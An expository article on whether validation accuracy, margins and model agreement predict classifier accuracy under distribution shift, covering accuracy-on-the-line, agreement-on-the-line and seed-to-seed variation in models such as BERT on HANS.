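# Do In-Distribution Margins and Validation Accuracy Predict How a Classifier Performs on New Data?

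## Validation accuracy, distribution shift and margins: the basic ideas

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", or a scan "healthy" or "diseased". Training adjusts the program's parameters until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples. Developers usually train many candidates and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training.

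Suppose two pedestrian classifiers both score 95 percent on held-out photographs, all taken by day, but on the road at night one gets 90 percent right and the other 60. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a known problem called underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) defines it as a substantial difference in out-of-distribution performance between models with similar validation accuracy. Models can easily tie on validation data. In the medical-image experiments of *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), 85 to 100 percent of retrained models were statistically indistinguishable from the first one. D'Amour and colleagues, as summarised in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), argued that stress tests should decide whether a predictor is credible.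 That works if someone already has suitable test data, such as night photographs. It is harder to know whether any measurement on the daytime photographs alone could have told the two classifiers apart. One candidate is the margin, roughly the distance between an example and the point where the classifier would change its answer.

### Two kinds of new data

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* traces the field back to one trick: split the data in two, do anything with one part for training, and rank the models on the other. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, shows why the split is necessary with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so this classifier scores 100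 percent on its training data (unless two identical inputs carry different labels), however badly it does on other data. The generalisation gap for another set of data is the difference between training accuracy and accuracy on that set.

Practitioners usually split their data into three sets. They use training data to fit each classifier's parameters, validation data to choose among the trained classifiers, and test data to make a final estimate of the accuracy of the one they chose. Held-out data are a fair sample because the trained classifier would be the same if a held-out example were replaced with a fresh one from the same source. On average, then, its accuracy on held-out examples equals its accuracy on fresh ones.

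"New data" can mean fresh examples of the kind the classifier trained on or examples of a different kind, and the reasoning above covers only the first. The training examples come from a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. In-distribution (ID) data also come from P, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from some other distribution Q.

Q can differ from P in several ways. A joint distribution factors either as P(x)·P(y|x), the inputs times the labelling rule, or as P(y)·P(x|y), the class frequencies times the appearance of each class. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives three standard kinds of shift by holding one of these factors fixed:

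- Covariate shift changes the inputs and leaves the labelling rule P(y|x) alone. The example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model that trains on daytime images and then works at night.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift, changes how often each class occurs and leaves the appearance of each class, P(x|y), alone.
- Concept shift changes the labelling rule itself while the inputs stay the same. It tends to happen where a class depends on a frame of reference, as "expensive" does.

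Label shift can change which of two classifiers is more accurate. Suppose that, all year round, 80 percent of a clinic's flu patients have a fever, as do 20 percent of its other patients. In summer, when one patient in ten has flu, always answering "no flu" is right 90 percent of the time, and answering "flu" only when there is a fever is right 80 percent of the time. In winter, when half the patients have flu, the first rule's accuracy drops to 50 percent and the fever rule's stays at 80. A developer who chose the rule with the higher validation accuracy in summer would therefore have the less accurate one in winter.

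In the flu example, the input does not determine the label, so a change in class frequencies also changes the best guess for a feverish patient. When the input does determine the label, as in a clear photograph of a pedestrian, the correct rule stays the same even if the frequencies change. Most work on margins and shifted data concerns such cases, so from here on "OOD data" means data with the same classes and the same correct labelling rule, unless stated otherwise. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that all these names are diagnostic language, and that a method relying on one of them is only as good as the evidence that the factor it assumes to be stable is in fact stable.

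### What a validation score guarantees

How far can validation accuracy lie from true accuracy on P? Answering this takes no theory of learning. Once the classifier is fixed, each validation example is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability a, where a is the true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent tosses, gives the following for n examples: the probability that validation accuracy misses a by ε or more is at most

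2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting this bound to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With n = 10,000 fresh examples, ε is 0.0136, so validation accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy on the same distribution, at 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 examples, ε is 4.3 points, and halving it takes four times the data. The confidence level means that at least 95 in 100 randomly drawn validation sets of a given size would give a score that close to the true accuracy.

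The formula has no term for the classifier, so the guarantee is the same for a linear rule with ten parameters and a network with ten billion. This is why validation can work for deep networks even where theory cannot explain why they generalise.

Seldin derives a bound that tightens as the error rate falls. For a classifier that misclassifies 1 percent of 10,000 examples, it puts the true error rate below about 1.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. In the same case, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 2.2 percent.

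Validation accuracy is a less reliable guide when it is used to choose among many classifiers. Seldin compares this to a selector who lets each archer shoot once and sends the one with the best shot to a competition. The best shot is partly luck, and the more mediocre archers there are, the more likely it is that the selector will choose one of them. If a thousand classifiers, each with a true accuracy of exactly 90 percent and errors independent of the others', are tested on the same 10,000-example validation set, the top score will typically be about 91 percent.

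The standard correction is the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the candidates. In Zhao's version for k classifiers, ε becomes √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n). For k = 1,000 that is 2.3 points instead of 1.4, and for a million candidates it is 3.0, so ε grows slowly with k. This calculation requires the list of candidates to be complete before anyone sees a validation score, so it no longer applies once developers use the scores to design further candidates. Calling the data a test set doesn't change this. Seldin describes a developer who dislikes a test result, goes back and trains a neural network, and adopts it because it does better on the same test data. The developer has used those data as a validation set, so the winning score is biased upwards.

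A fresh sample from P eliminates the selection problem but does not address distribution shift. The coin in Hoeffding's argument has bias a because the validation examples come from P, and data from Q correspond to a different coin. Zhao writes the error on Q as the error on P plus a term for the change of distribution. Collecting more validation data measures the first term more precisely but does not measure the second. If 30 percent of the images after deployment are night scenes and the rest resemble the validation set, a daytime accuracy of 95 percent is compatible with any overall accuracy from 66.5 to 96.5 percent.

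Zhao proves that, without assumptions, no procedure can do better with the same data. Zhao considers a set of inputs that occur under Q but never under P, such as the night scenes, and two worlds whose labelling rules give opposite answers on that set but agree everywhere else. The training and validation data are identical in both worlds, so any procedure that uses only those data produces the same classifier in both. In at least one of the worlds, that classifier is wrong on half or more of the night scenes.

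Nobody expects pedestrians to swap labels at dusk, and assuming an unchanged labelling rule excludes that. But even with one labelling rule, two classifiers could agree on every daytime image and disagree on every night scene. They would have equal accuracy on any daytime validation set, however large, so telling them apart with daytime data requires measuring something other than whether their answers are right.

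### The margin of a linear classifier

The simplest place to define such a measurement is a linear classifier with two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. It computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each input feature, and b is an offset, and it answers with the sign of the result. The inputs for which w·x + b = 0 form the decision boundary, a straight line if there are two features. The geometric margin of an example (x, y) is

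y(w·x + b)/‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. This is the distance from x to the boundary, with a plus sign if the classifier gets the example right and a minus sign if it gets it wrong.

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the point x = (2, 1) has label +1, then w·x + b = 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the margin is 5/5 = 1. Ng and Ma (2019) derive the margin formula in *CS229 Lecture Notes* by moving from x straight towards the boundary, opposite to w, and solving for the distance at which w·x + b reaches zero. In this example, moving one unit leads to (1.4, 0.2), where 3 × 1.4 + 4 × 0.2 − 5 = 0. Moving the point by less than 1 in any direction doesn't change its predicted label.

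Another classifier answers +1 whenever the first feature exceeds 1.9. It also gets (2, 1) right, with a margin of 0.1. Accuracy counts one correct answer for each classifier. In general, accuracy is the share of examples with a positive margin, and it ignores the size of the margin. The two daytime classifiers might differ in the size of their margins.

Each example in a dataset has its own margin. One can summarise these margins by the smallest, as Ng and Ma do for the training set, or look at the margin distribution, which is the spread of all of them. The support vector machine is based on the smallest margin, and the classical theorems linking margins to error on same-distribution data come from that method.

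Dividing by ‖w‖ keeps the margin the same when w and b are multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose we double both in the example, to w = (6, 8) and b = −10. Then y(w·x + b), which Ng and Ma call the functional margin, goes from 5 to 10. The boundary and the classification of every input stay the same, and the geometric margin is still 1.

### Margins in a neural network

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers to produce one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Its decision boundary is curved, and there is more than one sensible place to measure a distance. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) points out that researchers use the word "margin" for three different quantities, often without saying which.

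The output margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a photograph of a dog gets scores of 4.0 for dog, 2.5 for wolf and 1.0 for cat, its output margin is 1.5. Computing it takes one run of the network.

The input margin, the counterpart of the geometric margin, is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the correct class and some other class have equal scores. For a photograph, this is the smallest change to the pixels that makes the two scores equal. Finding it exactly is intractable for deep networks, so Mouton and colleagues start from a first-order approximation. They divide the difference between the two scores by the length of its gradient, which measures how fast the difference shrinks as the input moves in the worst direction. A difference of 1.5 gives an approximate distance of 3 if the gradient has length 0.5, but only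 0.1 if it has length 15, so two networks with equal output margins on a photograph can have input margins that differ thirtyfold. For a linear classifier, the approximation is exact and matches the formula above. For a network, repeating it in small steps brings the estimate closer to the true boundary.

The same idea applies inside the network. Each layer turns the photograph into a list of numbers, called its activations, and the hidden margin at that layer is how far the activations would have to move to produce a tie.

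Doubling causes the same problem here as in the linear case. Multiplying the weights and offsets of the network's last layer by two changes the dog photograph's scores to 8, 5 and 2. The output margin rises from 1.5 to 3, but the network still gives the same answer on every input. The probability of "dog" also rises from 79 percent to 95 percent under the softmax function, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities. Training produces this kind of inflation. Zhao notes that once a linear classifier separates the training classes, multiplying its weights by a large constant lowers the usual training loss further without changing the classifier's answers. A larger raw output margin may therefore mean only that a model trained for longer.

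Output margins are comparable across models only after normalisation, which divides them by some measure of the network's scale so that the factor of two cancels. Sutherland (2025), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, gives a version for networks in which multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by α^L. One example is a network of L layers without offsets, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights in three layers of such a network makes the scores eight times as large. Dividing the smallest margin by ‖w‖^L, where w now stands for all the weights together, removes the effect of scale.

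Input margins don't need correcting for scale, because doubling the scores doesn't move the points where two classes tie. They do depend on the units of the input, so pixel values from 0 to 255 give different margins than values from 0 to 1. Hidden margins do need correcting for scale. If we double the weights and offsets leading into a layer of ReLU units and halve the weights leading out, the hidden margin at that layer doubles, but the network's output stays the same for every input. Mouton and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the total variance of the layer's activations. Strictly, the square root of the variance cancels a doubling, because the variance itself quadruples.

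No single normaliser removes every arbitrary choice of scale. In a two-layer network whose layers each have weights of length 1, the divisor ‖w‖² is 2. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the divisor to 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, which cuts the normalised margin by more than half. A ranking of models by normalised margin can therefore depend on the choice of normaliser.

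## When validation accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data

On many of the shifts that researchers have measured, the models with the best validation accuracy are also the most accurate on the new data, even where every model gets worse. This pattern isn't guaranteed, because two classifiers that are equally accurate on daytime data could in principle differ by almost any amount on nighttime data. Early evidence for the pattern came from an attempt to repeat two well-known tests.

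### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Researchers had compared models on its 10,000 test images for years, in effect using them as validation data, so the published scores might have been too high. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) made a new test set of about 2,000 images to check this. They took the images from the same source as the originals and matched the mix of search keywords. One author picked candidates and another filtered them, as had been done for the original dataset. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete.

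All 30 models did worse on the new data. The accuracy of VGG and ResNet, two widely used types of network, fell from about 93 percent to about 85 percent. But the models' ranking hardly changed. Most moved by two places or fewer, and none moved by more than four.

A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did the same for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, where they had added more models. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83 to 72 percent and from first to third place. AlexNet, a much older network, dropped from 56.5 to 44.0 percent but stayed in 64th place.

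A straight line fits these results well. On CIFAR-10 it is

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 percent,

and on ImageNet the slope is 1.11. A slope above 1 means that the better models lost less. Overfitting to the old test images should have produced the opposite, because the later and better models had the most opportunity to profit from it. (An equal inflation of every score would not show up in the slope, and Recht and colleagues say they can't exclude it.) Sampling error accounts for only about one point.

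The remaining explanation is a difference in the images themselves. To test the effect of image selection, the team built three ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how readily crowd workers had matched each photograph to its class. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original score to 2.1 points above it. Even a careful attempt to copy the distribution P had therefore produced a different distribution Q.

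### Ranking and level

Models can keep their ranking on new data without keeping their level of accuracy, as happened on the rebuilt ImageNet. The ranking is enough for a developer who only has to choose between two models. But a hospital deciding whether a model is good enough to use needs to know how accurate it will be on new data, because even the best of 60 models may be too inaccurate.

If OOD accuracy is an increasing function of ID accuracy, ranking classifiers by ID accuracy also ranks them by OOD accuracy. Predicting a classifier's actual OOD accuracy requires knowing that function, and fitting it normally requires labelled examples of the new data.

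### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested for the same pattern on other shifts. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On most of the shifts they studied, the points fell near one straight line once they put both accuracies on the probit scale.

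The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 97.7 percent becomes about 2. A line in raw accuracy can't hold over the whole range, because accuracy has limits: the CIFAR-10 formula above gives a score of zero for a model with an original accuracy of 43 percent, although guessing gets 10. The probit scale stretches the ends so that it has no limits. The line is then

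Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

With a slope a of 0.9 and an intercept b of −0.6, the line maps an ID accuracy of 90 percent, which has a probit of 1.28, to a probit of 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.6 = 0.55, or 71 percent accuracy on the new data. It maps 95 percent to 81 percent, and 99 percent to 93 percent. Raising ID accuracy from 90 to 95 percent therefore raises accuracy on the new data by ten points, so a slope below 1 on the probit scale is compatible with the slopes above 1 that Recht and colleagues found in raw accuracy.

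The table gives the fits for some of these shifts. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy (on the probit scale) that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
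| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the 2019 rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, regularisation or training time moved it along the line but not off it, as did cutting the CIFAR-10 training set to as little as 1 percent of its size. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for several of these shifts, including the two rebuilt test sets, the line predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point for any model with standard training. If they are right, two such models with 95 percent validation accuracy could not score 90 and 60 percent on the new data from one of these shifts.

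A high R² is weaker evidence about models with similar accuracy. It measures prediction errors relative to the variation in accuracy across all the models, which on CIFAR-10 range from poor to nearly perfect, while developers usually choose among models near the top. In the 2018 study, two networks that scored 97.1 percent on the original images scored 93.0 and 91.9 percent on the new ones. Cutout, a training method that blanks out patches of each image, raised one network's original score by 0.12 points and its new score by about 1.5 points. With 2,000 test images, each new score is uncertain by about a point, so some of these differences are noise. Still, small differences in validation accuracy clearly don't determine how the best models rank on new data.

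### Shifts and models that break the pattern

Miller and colleagues also found that the pattern fails on Camelyon17-WILDS, where models classify patches of tissue from several hospitals by whether they contain a tumour. On patches from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95 percent ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent. ID accuracy predicted neither the models' ranking nor their level of accuracy at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation, but strong data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, reduced it.

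Accuracy also fails to follow the line under some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10. With fog the fit is nearly perfect, but with independent random noise on every pixel R² falls to 0.44. It rises to 0.93 if the noise has the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels vary together as they do in photographs. Miller and colleagues' theoretical reason for trying this was a derivation of the line for Gaussian data that involves the margin. They have no general rule for predicting which shifts will produce a line.

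The relationship between the two accuracies depends on the models as well as the shift. On the wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, which fit their line only loosely. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet shows animals from more angles than the wildlife cameras do. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, fine-tuned ImageNet networks were more accurate on both original and shifted data but stayed on the same line as other models. ImageNet networks applied to CIFAR-10 without any training on it followed a different line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets.

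### Effective robustness

Because higher ID accuracy usually brings higher OOD accuracy, a rise in OOD accuracy alone doesn't show that a training method has made a model more robust. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend measuring effective robustness, a term they take from earlier work by Taori and others. It is the model's height above the line that ordinary models follow:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

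On the example line, a model with 95 percent ID accuracy should get 81 percent on the new data. If it gets 84, its effective robustness is 3 points.

Large values are rare among models trained only on ID data. According to Miller and colleagues, earlier studies tried many interventions on ImageNet-V2, the satellite images and a third shift, and none beat standard training. Recht and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model trained to withstand small worst-case changes to the pixels, which in effect means training for larger input margins. It fell almost exactly on the line. This is only one model on one mild shift, but it is a first sign that a larger input margin does not automatically help.

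Effective robustness alone is no use for choosing a model, because making a classifier worse can leave it with a high score. If the classifier with 95 percent ID and 81 percent OOD accuracy answers at random half the time on a ten-class task, its accuracies drop to 52.5 and 45.5 percent. The line predicts only 29 percent OOD accuracy for a model with 52.5 percent ID accuracy, so the degraded classifier has an effective robustness of 16 points. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing in random answers always moves a model along a straight line in raw accuracy, which is a curve on the probit scale.

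If models' accuracy on shifted data closely follows a linear trend with their validation accuracy, a margin can add little to the prediction, because only a model's distance from the line is left to predict. On shifts like Camelyon17, validation accuracy leaves much more of the variation in models' shifted accuracy unexplained.

### Why models might fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a probit line could arise, which they stress is an illustration and not the true explanation. Give every image a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy works out as

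Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit of a classifier's accuracy is a linear function of its skill s. The same holds for a second test set with another μ and σ, so the two probits are linear functions of each other. A harder test set lowers the line, and one with more varied difficulty flattens it. For instance, if the old difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 and the new ones are 0.94 higher on average with a standard deviation of 1.21, we get the example line with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.6. This result depends on the assumption that one number describes a classifier's skill on both sets. A classifier that is good at daytime scenes and bad at night scenes violates that assumption.

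Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, replace the single skill with something measurable, the tendency of image classifiers to get the same images right. On ImageNet, the probability that two models are both right or both wrong is about 0.25 higher than it would be if they erred independently. Mania and Sra idealise this by assuming that the models are ordered, meaning that a more accurate model gets right everything that a less accurate one does.

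Suppose three ordered models have accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent on P. All three get 60 percent of the examples right. Only the weakest model gets the next 10 percent wrong, only the best gets a further 10 percent right, and all three get the last 20 percent wrong. Suppose the distribution then shifts and these groups change size. The accuracy gap between the weakest and middle models is now the new size of the second group, and the gap between the middle and best models is that of the third. If both groups grow or shrink by the same factor, the gaps stay equal and the three models lie on a line.

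If the factors differ, the middle model is off the line, but the size of the difference limits how far. Mania and Sra found that, apart from an allowance of less than a percentage point, such groups shrank by at most 31 percent or grew by at most 38 percent between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Without the allowance, each 10 percent group could end up between 6.9 and 13.8 percent. In the worst case, with one group at each extreme, the middle model is off the line by half the difference, or 3.45 points. The allowance raises this bound to 5.5 points.

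The argument needs both assumptions. If nothing limits the shift, the second group can grow from 10 to 40 percent while the third disappears, and three ordered models can score 50, 90 and 90 percent. Mania and Sra construct a case in which the limits hold but the models err independently, and the scores are 64.6, 57.3 and 82.6 percent, so the middle model falls below the weakest. Real models are much closer to being ordered. For pairs drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the probability that the weaker model is right and the stronger is wrong was always under 9 percent, and under 5 percent for about three quarters of the pairs.

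The same reasoning shows how unusual a shift must be to separate two classifiers with equal validation accuracy. If both score 95 percent on daytime photographs, but at night the first scores 90 percent and the second 60, then the first is right and the second wrong on at least 30 percent of night photographs. This can happen on at most 5 percent of daytime photographs, because the second classifier is wrong on only 5 percent of them. The shift must therefore have made such photographs at least six times as common. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the comparable factor was at most about 1.4.

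This explanation is incomplete. The bound of 5.5 points is much looser than the fits Miller and colleagues observed. Checking that a shift is mild enough requires labelled examples from Q, which a developer usually lacks. The argument also starts from the similarity of the models without explaining why networks with different designs should get the same images right.

### Estimating the line without labels

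Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line from unlabelled data. The agreement of two classifiers is the share of inputs to which they give the same answer, right or wrong. Baek and colleagues plotted OOD agreement against ID agreement for many pairs of neural networks, again on the probit scale. When the accuracies lay close to a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines were nearly the same. For the rebuilt CIFAR-10, the accuracy line had slope 0.842 and intercept −0.216, and the agreement line had slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205. On Camelyon17 both fits were poor, with an R² of 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement.

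The simplest version of their method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on ID inputs and on unlabelled OOD inputs.
2. Fit a line to these agreements on the probit scale.
3. Put each network's validation accuracy through that line to estimate its OOD accuracy.

Suppose one pair of pedestrian classifiers agrees on 90 percent of daytime photographs and 71 percent of night ones, and another pair agrees on 95 and 81 percent. The line through these points has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.6, so a classifier with 95 percent validation accuracy should get about 81 percent at night. A refined version of the method also uses how often each network agrees with the others. Its average error was 1.1 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10, 2.1 on ImageNet-V2 and 1.3 on the satellite images. The error was about 5 points on Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs,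 where the agreement line was a visibly poor fit.

Agreement gives a developer some warning of when not to trust the ranking, as well as an estimate of accuracy at night. But measuring it requires photographs taken at night, though they don't need labels. The method also relies on an observed pattern that the definition of agreement doesn't guarantee, since two networks that make identical mistakes at night agree perfectly. In the 2022 experiments, the lines for agreement and accuracy matched for neural networks, but for other types of classifier, such as random forests, agreement followed a different line.

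Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, show when the agreement line matches the accuracy line for linear classifiers and two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points. If the shift only rescales the distance between the clouds or their width, every linear classifier lies exactly on one accuracy line. Agreement between two classifiers depends on their accuracies and on how similar they are, measured by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors after an adjustment for the shape of the clouds. Agreement follows the accuracy line only if this cosine is within a range that narrows and moves towards zero as the shift gets larger.

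Training from random starting weights can put classifiers in that range. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter represent a trained classifier as a mixture of the best possible classifier and a random direction left over from its starting weights. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which keeps the similarity low and predictable. This no longer holds if a few directions account for most of the variation in the data.

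They also prove that when a model is far from the accuracy line, one component of the agreement's deviation must also be large. If the best classifier has 97.7 percent ID accuracy, the outlier has 84 percent and the slope is 0.8, that component is at least 0.83 times the outlier's deviation from the accuracy line. This makes false reassurance less likely, but the agreement's deviation has two other components, which could offset the first.

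The theory matches some failures on real images. The same team trained linear probes on CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes a fixed network's internal activations as input. Of 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10, six gave a noticeably worse fit for agreement than for accuracy, and in those six a few directions accounted for more of the variation. With random pixel noise, R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement. Miller and colleagues had found an R² of only 0.44 for accuracy under this kind of noise, using models trained on CIFAR-10 itself. The difference is further evidence that the line depends on the models as well as the shift.

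### Pretrained and language models

Most current systems start from a large pretrained model, which blurs the distinction between ID and OOD data because the pretraining data may resemble either. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, fine-tuned eleven language models of up to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested the models on passages from sources such as Reddit and Amazon reviews. The models all fell on one accuracy line, although they had been pretrained on different text. Earlier work on images found different lines for differently pretrained models. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the text collections were more alike than the image collections.

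Estimating the line from agreement takes more care with such models. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement falls less on new data than their accuracy does, and the estimates come out too high. Shuffling the training data or giving each network a different subset did not fix this, but starting each network's final layer from different random weights did. For CLIP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this cut the average relative error from 37 percent with shuffling to 15 percent. The method was unreliable without any fine-tuning.

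Later evidence on language models is less direct. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) assumes that models with better in-domain scores tend to do better out of domain, and removes that effect statistically before comparing one out-of-domain test with another. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares accuracy with consistency, the share of questions that a model answers the same way after rewording. The correlation was 0.79 among models above 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller ones. A model can be consistently wrong, so consistency doesn't measure accuracy on the reworded questions. Each data point was one model on one dataset, so differences between datasets may account for part of either correlation.

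*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) is more relevant to margins because it tests whether a model's geometric properties predict its performance. One such property is the effective rank of the last-layer activations, roughly the number of directions over which they spread. It had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the model's loss on computer code, the OOD data. But including it in a regression did not improve the prediction of that loss, and ID loss was a better predictor than any geometric measure. A margin could likewise correlate with OOD accuracy only because both rise with ID accuracy. A fair test of margins therefore has to compare models with equal validation accuracy or correct for the difference.

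## When validation accuracy misleads

Validation accuracy can mislead a developer in two ways. Several models can tie on validation data but perform very differently on new data, so the score gives no basis for choosing among them. The relationship can also reverse, with models that have higher validation accuracy doing worse on new data. Researchers have found many such ties, often by training one network repeatedly and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The evidence for reversals is newer and harder to interpret.

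### A hundred runs of one language model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on MNLI. In this task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on held-out MNLI examples, and on average two runs gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the examples.

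McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on superficial cues. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. A model that answers "implied" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second gets every such pair wrong. On pairs with overlapping words and no implication, the runs' accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent. On simple swaps of subject and object, it ranged from 0 to 66 percent and averaged 19 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

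Where the words overlapped and the first sentence did imply the second, every run scored between 93 and 98 percent, so the better runs were not just answering "not implied" more often. On some other parts of HANS, the runs varied little because they all failed. On passive sentences, for example, none got more than 4 percent right. Equal MNLI scores therefore hid both large differences between the runs and a weakness they all shared.

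D'Amour and colleagues attribute such underspecification to the training objective, because models that behave differently out of distribution can satisfy it equally well. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the training loss has many equally good minima, so the order of the examples alone can determine which one a run reaches. They suggest that training data with a wider range of sentence structures would leave fewer such minima.

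HANS is a much larger shift than the rebuilt image test sets. The best run was right and the worst wrong on at least 66 percent of its subject-object swaps, whereas an average pair of runs gave different answers on only 6.9 percent of MNLI examples. If the best and worst runs disagree on MNLI about as often as an average pair, examples on which they disagree are at least nine times as common among the swaps as in MNLI. The corresponding factor between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 is at most about 1.4.

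### Different strategies in the same set of runs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for a structure behind these differences, using the MNLI models that McCoy and colleagues had released. They took two trained networks with weights θ_A and θ_B and built intermediate networks with weights

αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

moving α from 0 to 1. At each step they measured the loss on ordinary MNLI validation data. If the loss rises along the way, a barrier separates the two networks.

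Juneja and colleagues compared the five best and the five worst runs on the word-overlap part of HANS. Runs within each group connected well to each other, but large barriers separated the two groups. They then grouped all the runs by the size of the barriers between them and found two clusters. Runs in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Runs in the larger cluster accounted for sentence structure but had faulty rules of their own. A run's position relative to the clusters predicted its HANS accuracy much better than sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights.

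Longer training does not necessarily move a run into the better cluster. On a second task, recognising paraphrased questions, as training continued, runs near the boundary between the clusters sometimes crossed it, but runs near the centre of either cluster moved further into that cluster.

Juneja and colleagues measured the barriers on ID data alone, so ID measures other than accuracy can carry information about OOD behaviour. However, the clusters also differed in validation performance, so the barriers may partly reflect small differences that were already visible. The barriers also sort runs into groups without showing which group is better, and finding that out required testing on HANS.

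### Speech recognition and malicious prompts

Such ties also occur in current systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with 2 billion parameters on 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Six runs started from identical weights but used different seeds. Their word error rates, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words, were within 0.04 points of each other on held-out LibriSpeech recordings but up to 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings.

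The run with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest error on Common Voice. This is weak evidence of a reversal, since it would happen by chance one time in six. Three seeds of a larger version of the model showed the same pattern less strongly, with a spread of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

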